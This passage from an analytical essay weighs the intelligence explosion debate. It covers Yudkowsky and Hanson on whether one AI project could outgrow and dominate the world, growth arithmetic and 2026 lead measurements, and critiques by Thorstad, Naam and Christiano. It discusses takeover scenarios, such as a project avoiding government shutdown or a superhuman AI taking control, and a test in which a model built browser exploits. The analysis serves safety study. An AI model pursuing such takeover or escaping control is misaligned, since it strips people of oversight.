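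Improvements to a program's code would be just as hard to share. A system could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to a system built on different principles. A few very general algorithms might be worth trading, but he thought that any system able to understand and install them would already be good enough at AI theory to start its own explosion.

Yudkowsky's other barrier is between AI systems and people. AI systems might learn to trade improvements with one another, but nobody can install a better learning algorithm in a human brain, whose cells fire at most about a hundred times a second. He compared humanity in such an economy to a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology. Fast AI systems might not hire people either, if explaining a task took longer than doing it.

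This second barrier doesn't help one project beat another. If many AI systems shared everything they learned, no single project would dominate, but people could still lose control of the world to all of them together. Yudkowsky made this point, so a strong case against a local explosion answers only part of his concern.

### Could a leader do without trade?

Engelbart's laboratory depended on outsiders for most of its progress. In the post "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a project could do the outsiders' work itself. Computers had helped people build better computers for decades, but no country had gained an advantage from them comparable to America's brief monopoly on the atomic bomb. Anyone who wrote better software still bought chips and electricity from other companies, and couldn't improve how those companies made them.

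A molecular factory, a hypothetical machine that builds things atom by atom, could make its own spare parts and solar cells, as well as more factories. But Yudkowsky didn't think the first country to build one would automatically win. That country would still need designs for weapons or some other means of control. Rivals might also have factories that could make 90% or 99% of their own parts, in which case no country would suddenly be far ahead.

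The situation becomes less stable if the researchers are software too. If they run at ten thousand times human speed, a fifty-minute lead amounts to nearly a year of research, which the leader could use to make its researchers faster still. Yudkowsky used this scenario to argue that a small lead matters more the less competitors depend on outsiders, though he didn't expect this particular future.

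Hanson replied the same day with extracts from "Dreams of Autarky", an essay he had written in 1999. He thought futurists habitually expected too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. For instance, people imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, although colonies in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier and hardly anyone wants to build those. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade also improve and stay far ahead.

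Yudkowsky answered that an ordinary computer does its own calculations and doesn't send the hard ones to distant specialised processors. That was a fair point in 2008, but most people who use a leading AI model now send their requests to a data centre full of specialised chips.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) revisits the dispute with countries instead of small projects. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the largest economy grows fastest and its share of world output keeps rising. But countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country, alone or with its allies, would have to start with more than half of world output.

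This argument works against a small project. The rest of the world is much bigger, so if size alone determined the growth rate, the rest of the world would grow faster. To outgrow it, a small project needs some other advantage that outsiders don't share.

Self-sufficiency would also be expensive. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Forethought imagines that a complete break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output could still outgrow the rest of the world after such a loss if its economy were doubling every few weeks or months. It could also negotiate better terms by threatening to stop trading. Forethought thinks copying is a much more serious obstacle than the loss of trade.

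### How long overtaking would take

Suppose a project has 0.1% of the world's productive capacity and doubles it every month, while everyone else's capacity doubles every year. The rest of the world starts 999 times as large, so the project needs almost exactly ten more doublings than the rest to catch up. The rest completes a twelfth of a doubling each month, so the project gains eleven twelfths of a doubling a month and overtakes everyone else combined in about 11 months.

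If leaks allow the rest of the world to double every two months, the project gains only half a doubling a month and needs about 20 months. If the rest grows as fast as the project, the project never overtakes it. In general, for a starting share *s* and doubling times of *a* months for the project and *b* months for the rest, the time in months is

log₂[(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*] ÷ (1/*a* − 1/*b*).

| Project doubles every | Rest of the world doubles every | Time to overtake from 0.1% | Time to overtake from 10% |
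|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 months | 11 months | 3.5 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 20 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 10 years | 3 years |
| 1 month | 1 month | Never | Never |

The third row has the same ratio of growth rates as the second, but the project takes six times as long. A project that grows twice as fast as everyone else can take over quickly only if everyone is growing very fast.

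Because of leaks, the project also has to grow much more before it wins. To overtake a world that doubles yearly, it has to increase its capacity about 1,900-fold. If the world doubles every two months, it needs about a million-fold increase. If an energy shortage or some other constraint limited the project to a 10,000-fold increase, it would win in the first case. In the second, it would stall with about 9% of the total while the others kept growing.

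"Capacity" can mean software or physical production, and a company might overtake the world in software long before it had many factories. Forethought has calculated how long it would take to catch up in physical production. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so a company that somehow acquired $1 trillion would have to double it nine times. To do that during a nine-month monopoly on advanced AI, it would need factories and robots that doubled every month. At a more cautious estimate of one doubling a year, catching up would take nearly nine years.

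Forethought concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world but probably wouldn't. In a later note in the same piece, it considers this somewhat more likely because a software explosion might come first and speed up the building of robots. The company would also have to persuade or outmanoeuvre its own government throughout.

### How large the leads are in 2026

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

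Other measures give similar or somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in cybersecurity, although Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests. The lag also depends on which models are compared. A discussion of *How far behind are open models?* puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro five months behind if it is matched with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but eight or nine months behind if it is matched with OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro.

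The leading closed companies are even closer to one another. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models tied for first place on Epoch's index with 169 points, and Google's had 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by 11 November. If 8 points is worth about four months, a 5-point lead is worth about two and a half months.

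At present growth rates, leads like these are far too small for one project to dominate the world. They would matter much more if progress sped up, which is one of Ord's reasons for thinking that self-improvement favours the leader. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete. Mozilla calculates that closed models double that length every 5.5 months, which means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

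Mozilla also found that open-weight models were doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If the leaders were pulling away, they would be growing faster than the rest, so this is evidence against a runaway lead, at least up to the summer of 2026.

These comparisons leave out models that companies keep private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, a competitor three months behind the released version is six months behind the company's newest internal model. Private models are also the ones that would drive a local explosion, so its early stages might not show up in public scores. Public scores do rule out a large, lasting lead among the models that customers can buy.

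### Copying, chips and governments

Competitors can partly close a gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

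Distillation also gets around the barrier Yudkowsky described with the apple. The two systems don't need the same internal concepts, because one can learn from the other's ordinary text. A company can limit this by selling fewer answers, but then it loses revenue, which is the conflict Hanson described.

Leaks might become rarer if AI takes over the research. Replying to Forethought under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argues that human staff and spies would no longer have access to the important secrets, and that a company could stop its AI systems from leaking more easily than it could stop a whole industry of people. The commenter thinks that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, could then outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

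This is a good reason not to assume that today's leaks will continue, but it doesn't cover what competitors can learn from finished products. Forethought points out that OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier to build, simply by showing that results improved with more computing at the time of use. Selling AI abroad also spreads technology. If German workers used American AI systems to learn how to build better robots in German factories, many of the robots and much of the practical knowledge would be in Germany.

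Chips are harder to copy than ideas. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these overseas chips. Such controls widen the lead of the US as a whole but do little to help one American company outgrow another.

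Governments can also hold back the leader. During the 2008 debate, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. The US has not nationalised an AI company, but it can intervene quickly. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July.

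UberTool's plan depended on nobody stopping it before it became too strong to stop. Anthropic lost the use of its best products for more than two weeks, at a time when a lead amounted to only a few months. But an order to stop selling a model does not necessarily stop a company from using it for research. A government could also take over the leading project and pool the country's chips, which might make one project more likely to dominate.

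### Which predictions of 2008 held

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay written about fifteen years after the debate, checks the predictions both men made along the way and concludes that Hanson did a little better overall. The table is based on the essay's verdicts.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc's hand-written store of knowledge a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
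| Which would come first, AI or software copies of brains? | AI | Probably copies | Yudkowsky |
| Could different systems easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, once designs became standard | Hanson |
| Would one project's improvements help others much? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Did progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated content | Hanson |

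The rows on sharing matter most for a local explosion. Hanson had predicted that AI would start with a wide variety of designs and then settle on a few, as cars did after early experiments with steam. By the time of the essay, most of the field had settled on neural networks, and largely on the transformer. An improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text, in any company that learns of it. Researchers can also combine some models by averaging their weights, which would make little sense if each model stored its knowledge in a form unique to it.

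Yudkowsky also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but capable AI has in practice needed enormous amounts of computing. The essay dates the shift to large-scale computing to 2012, when the makers of AlexNet used graphics chips to train a much larger image-recognition network than they otherwise could have. Algorithms have also improved greatly, so Hanson was only partly right on this point.

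He was also closer to right about who would lead. Yudkowsky often spoke of a "brain in a box in a basement", and in 2011 he remarked that government attempts to develop AI seemed to produce nothing. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* questions why he expected a small organisation to beat Google or the US Department of Defense. Large companies with huge data centres now lead the field. Yudkowsky's doubt about governments has held up better, since they still don't build the leading models.

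Yudkowsky wrote that his analysis ruled out programmers smoothly improving an AI past the level of a very intelligent human without setting off an intelligence explosion. Something like this seems to have happened in mathematics and programming. But today's models are still worse than people at some kinds of judgement, and their role in improving themselves is growing, so he could reasonably say that the prediction hasn't been settled.

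These results show that the barriers to sharing, one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for expecting gains to stay local, have so far been much lower than he thought. They don't settle the main dispute, because neither man's forecast of what very advanced AI would do can be tested yet.

### Domination and transformation

Leaks affect the claim that one project will dominate the world very differently from the claim that AI will transform the world, though people often treat the two claims as the same. In the earlier example, a project starts with 0.1% of the world's capacity and doubles its own capacity every month. The table shows the position after 11 months.

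| What outsiders learn | Rest of the world doubles every | Project's share | World's total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 12 months | 52% | 4 times the starting level |
| Part of what the project learns | 2 months | 4% | 47 times |
| Everything | 1 month | 0.1% | 2,048 times |

With almost no leaks, the project outgrows everyone else, but the world only quadruples its capacity. With complete leaks, the project remains as small a part of the world as it was at the start, but the world changes enormously. Someone could therefore think a local explosion very unlikely and still expect AI to transform the world, as Hanson does.

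The example assumes that leaks don't slow the project down. In practice, a company that expects competitors to copy everything may spend less on research. Weak links would also keep economic output from rising as fast as capacity. Leaks therefore *can* strengthen a global transformation, most likely when the original inventors still earn enough to continue their research.

Leaks spread dangerous abilities as well. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, studied security fixes that had not yet reached users of the Firefox browser. It built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Z.ai doesn't lead the AI industry, and anyone with enough computing power can download its model and try the same thing.

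## Which step of the argument is weakest

Doubts about domination and about transformation may rest on different steps of the argument. People use the phrase "weakest link" for different things, so we have to be careful with it when looking for the weakest step.

In a feedback loop, the weakest link is usually the step with the smallest elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues define a loop's strength as the product of its elasticities, so a small elasticity is a good place to look for improvements. If the elasticities are 0.2 and 2, the strength is 0.4. Adding 0.1 to the smaller one raises the strength to 0.6, while adding 0.1 to the larger one raises it to only 0.42. In production, the weakest link is the scarcest task, such as teaching in a school that has unlimited worksheets.

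The weakest link in an argument is the premise most likely to be false, which can be completely different from the weakest link in the process the argument describes. Slow drug trials are a weak link in producing medicines, but the premise that drug trials are slow is almost certainly true. How far we should trust the argument depends only on how uncertain its premises are.

### How the steps combine

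The argument has five steps: AI can improve AI, the resulting loop is strong enough to matter, its gains reach other abilities, those abilities change the economy or the balance of power, and the record of contained loops doesn't rule this out. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though each step is likely.

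However, people can also make almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Giving Trump a 50% chance at each stage produced an estimate of about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky thinks this method is biased and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy, although one surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. In his view, forecasters forget that a candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than they thought, so the later stages deserve higher estimates. They are also reluctant to give a step a 98% chance even when it deserves one, and they leave out other ways of reaching the same result.

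The 33% above has some of these faults. AI already improves AI, so that step should get nearly 100%. The step about past cases only answers an objection, and it shouldn't lower the total again if the other estimates already allow for those cases. This leaves three uncertain steps, and multiplying them at 80% each gives 51%.

There may also be more than one route to the conclusion. Suppose AI could transform the world either through a self-improvement loop or through ordinary human-led progress, and each route has a 33% chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%, so the chance that at least one works is 55%.

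People who list many routes can make the opposite mistake of treating the routes as independent. Ten independent routes with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance that at least one works, but real routes often fail together. In the example with two routes, suppose there is a 40% chance of an obstacle that blocks both, such as AI never becoming good at physical work. If the obstacle is absent, each route independently has a 55% chance of working. Each still has a 33% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 55% to 48%.

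For steps in a chain, failing together has the reverse effect, making it more likely that every step holds. Suppose a single cause makes all five steps fail in 15% of cases, and each step is about 94% likely to hold in the other 85%. Each step still has roughly an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is a little over 60%, compared with 33% if the steps were independent. Multiplying the individual chances without checking for shared causes could therefore give an answer that is wrong by a factor of about two.

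### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that they would then improve themselves faster and faster until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He discusses a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim like this starts with a very low probability, so its defenders need excellent evidence and can't just show that such growth is possible.

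He also points out that accelerating growth often stops. World population had been growing faster and faster, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's main reason to expect the same in AI is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research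 effort.

The chip example weakens the case for an explosion less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times over that period, so an eighteenfold increase in effort means that each doubling raised the effort needed for the next by only about 14%. Davidson and colleagues took their low rate of diminishing returns for hardware from the same research, and that low rate is what makes explosive growth so easy in their model. Diminishing returns can therefore exist but be too weak to stop a loop that adds research effort quickly enough.

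Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* found that software progress was probably faster than the growth in the number of human researchers. That would put the return to research above one, high enough for an explosion if AI did all the research. But companies were also buying more computing power for experiments, so some of the progress that Forethought credits to the researchers may have come from the extra chips. Replacing the researchers with AI wouldn't by itself increase the number of chips.

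Thorstad's argument is strongest against an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. He separates that idea from weaker claims about AI and the economy, which he calls highly contentious but worth taking seriously. AI could have an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution without any machine becoming a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

### Naam's doubts about the loop

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, also doubts that growth would sustain itself, but he relies on measurements of the AI loop, whereas Thorstad argues from what usually happens in research. Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to keep itself going, which implies a current strength of only 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a strength of 0.585, which would need to rise by a factor of just 1.7.

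Naam also thinks companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace. If AI research became 30% harder each year and AI made researchers 30% more productive each year, AI would do more and more of the work, but progress would not speed up. This is a good reason not to treat the share of work done by AI as a measure of acceleration.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, several weeks after Naam's essay, fits poorly with such a weak loop. A loop with a strength of 0.2 can multiply steady growth by at most 1.25. METR's figures suggest that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast, which would take a strength of nearly 0.4 if the loop had already had its full effect. Both figures could still be right if some of the speed-up was a temporary jump as staff adopted the new tools, and METR's estimate is very uncertain. Naam's figure therefore looks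 too low, but his conclusion could still be right because even 0.4 is well below the threshold of one.

A defender of the loop can answer that AI companies will soon be able to run millions of artificial researchers. Naam doubts that such large groups of agents would bring dramatic gains in a later essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). Trammell's point about factories applies here too, since extra workers help less when the work has to happen in sequence.

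Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he may be doing the same. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, doubts that it matters much in practice whether an intelligence explosion happens. He writes that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" either way.

### What Hanson thought was missing

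Hanson raised a similar doubt near the end of the 2008 debate, in a post called "What Core Argument?" He understood Yudkowsky to mean that a single AI might go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week. Hanson measured capability by something like economic output. The system would have to grow from far weaker than one person to stronger than billions of people, which he put at about sixty doublings, or roughly one every three hours.

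Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had given very little reason to expect this. In real economies, dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the total usually still grows at a steady exponential rate. A model that includes only two of these factors and leaves out diminishing returns can easily produce explosive growth. Hanson agreed that evolution had probably designed the brain badly, but said this didn't show how quickly anyone could find many better designs.

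Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right to him either. He imagined that it would take some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could build things atom by atom, and then grow further. He thought the mental part of research would go a thousand times faster just from correcting the obvious flaws in human thinking, such as the time scientists spend on false leads. Hanson answered that seeing such flaws doesn't mean knowing how to build a mind, just as he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

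The next day, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument didn't require the explosion to happen within a week, and that two years would be fast enough. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unprecedented.

Today's AI companies are a better answer to Hanson's arithmetic than the one Yudkowsky had. They start above the level of one person because they already have thousands of staff, enormous numbers of chips and models that do much of their research. In the earlier example, a project with a thousandth of the world's capacity needed only about ten more doublings than everyone else. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

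But a project this large can't be hidden in a basement, which makes Hanson's other point more serious. To dominate the world, a company would need both a strong self-improvement loop and a way to stop its competitors from catching up and its government from shutting it down. If the claim is that one system will take over by outgrowing all others, this is probably the weakest step.

### Transformation without a loop

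The argument has assumed that self-improvement is what makes AI transformative. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, has long argued that it may not be. In his view, improving AI is one of many things people do, and machines will learn to do it at roughly the same time as other skilled work. In 2022 he guessed, very loosely, that AI would surpass people at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. For a while, people would still contribute to the parts of research that machines did badly, so progress would speed up gradually, over years.

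Christiano thinks AI could cross the loop's threshold well before progress becomes dramatic. He expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and most likely around a trillion. AI now makes Anthropic's progress perhaps 1.6 times as fast, so economists may soon be able to check this prediction, although a company's revenue is only a rough guide to the value its customers get.

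Christiano's 2022 expectation that AI would reach human level in software engineering at broadly the same time as in other work already looks doubtful. Since then, AI has advanced furthest in programming and mathematics, which are among the skills most useful for improving AI. This order is somewhat closer to what Yudkowsky expected, although today's systems learned to program largely from human examples rather than through a non-human talent for code.

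A colleague of Yudkowsky's agreed with Christiano that self-improvement might not come first, but still expected a sudden change. The colleague argued that natural selection pushed our ancestors past a threshold that chimpanzees never reached, after which the same kind of brain could do physics, economics and biology. AI might cross a similar threshold through ordinary training. The colleague conceded that the two of them had probably confused this threshold with the one for self-improvement. This is a large concession, because one of the main camps in the dispute then doesn't need a self-improvement loop either. But the evidence for such a threshold comes mainly from a single case, human evolution.

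Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like a brain, has a more specific reason to expect a jump. He thinks language models are powerful because they imitate human writing, which limits how far they can go beyond it. He attributes human intelligence largely to one fairly simple learning method used throughout the outer layer of the brain. He argues that the human genome is too small to contain a very complicated method, and that people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. If a small group of researchers found an equivalent method for machines, it might run on a single gaming chip, and the resulting AI could learn each new job much as a person does.

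Byrnes admits that large breakthroughs rarely arrive many years after they became possible, though he names wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. Cheaper computing makes the search easier. By one rough estimate, as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000, and will cost about $30,000 within five years. A critic replies that several different designs for language models have matched the standard one without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from size rather than a clever method. There is also a tension in the scenario, because if the method is simple enough for a small group to discover and needs little enough computation to run on a gaming chip, other people could copy it very quickly once they heard about it.

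A similar dispute surrounds *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Critics have called a fast, local takeoff a key part of the book's case. Without one, they argue, no single system would take over. AI would gain influence gradually, and people could release imperfect systems, watch them fail and correct the next version. One critic compares this to genetic engineering that makes each generation a little more capable, with no single moment when someone creates "the superhuman".

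Defenders answer that the book's argument requires only a point beyond which people could no longer correct a mistake. However slowly AI approached that point, they say, nobody would have practised on a system strong enough to take control. A gradual change might even be harder to stop, because there would be no obvious moment to raise the alarm. A slow takeoff doesn't guarantee safety, but the critics are right that it would give people far more chances to learn. If those lessons carry over to stronger systems, the book's conclusion becomes less certain.

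### Informed opinion in late 2026

By the second half of 2026, many people close to the field took an intelligence explosion seriously. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan et al., 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI research through international agreements. The signatories claimed that the companies were close to fully automating that research.

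Chan and colleagues' warning followed in September. Hinton co-wrote it with others including Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, the chief scientist of OpenAI, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic. They reason that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, while companies could run the equivalent of millions once machines can do the job. They want auditors inside the companies, mandatory reports on automation and possibly a limit on how fast capabilities may grow. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they also say an explosion is far from certain. Shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs could all prevent it.

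In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explained in November why he had changed his mind about when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The main reason came from mathematics, where AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, without showing much ability to ask deep questions of its own. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, where companies mostly care whether a new method works, not whether anyone understands why. The comparison works well for research that gives quick, clear results, but it is weaker for full-size experiments, because a large training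 run can take months while a proof can be checked quickly.

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at 10 to 20% over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. He isn't convinced that better AI could keep getting more progress from the same chips and data through many orders of magnitude. Daniel Kokotajlo, another guest, put the same chance above 50%, because he thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate all of AI research in 2027, and that faster progress would then remove other weaknesses such as slow learning.

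Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the difference wasn't huge. Evidence four times as likely under Kokotajlo's view as under Erdil's would raise someone's confidence in Kokotajlo's view from 20% to 50%. A careful measurement of whether AI can replace extra computing power might well provide such evidence.

Progress that is gradual in Christiano's sense can still be very fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless companies slow down.

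These people are not a representative sample, so their reasons deserve more weight than the number of signatures. Podcast hosts invite guests with strong views, and people who expect AI to matter enormously are more likely to work on it. AI companies also benefit when investors believe their products are powerful, though that doesn't explain why their scientists would ask for speed limits.

### The steps that every route needs

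A premise matters more if every route to the conclusion depends on it. In the earlier example with two routes, ruling out self-improvement would cut the chance of a transformation from 48% to 33%, because ordinary progress might still be enough. If the shared obstacle were certain to occur, the chance would be zero. So a self-sustaining loop may be the least certain part of the case for an explosion, but AI could still transform the world without one.

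On either route, AI has to become good at work that is hard to check. To transform the economy, it also has to strengthen the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model, and doing so depends largely on robots. For 2027, Erdil makes the modest prediction that AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. AI could affect the balance of power sooner, because software attacks, surveillance and military planning need fewer robots.

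The case that gains will spread to work that is hard to check has become stronger, but it isn't complete. Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that better learning methods are general by nature. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at writing and making images too. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming, then became useful elsewhere. AI companies could also measure general ability directly, for example by testing how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen.

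A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work, because a model can learn to score well without getting better at what people wanted. Patel replied with a study he had paid for, which compared the training texts and model designs of 2019 to 2026. In the study, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and most of the improvement came from filtering text and creating artificial examples. Human AI researchers did this without being experts in the subjects the texts covered, so an AI that does research might be able to do it too.

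That answers part of Wu's objection. Filtering text well makes a model better at predicting text, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether a business plan is sound or a patient received good care. Spreading the gains to hard-to-check work therefore looks like the weakest step in the argument that AI will transform the world. If the transformation has to be economic, spreading them to physical work looks nearly as weak. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. A model that learned to edit his videos after a few weeks of working with him would be better evidence that the gains spread to hard-to-check work than another famous proof.
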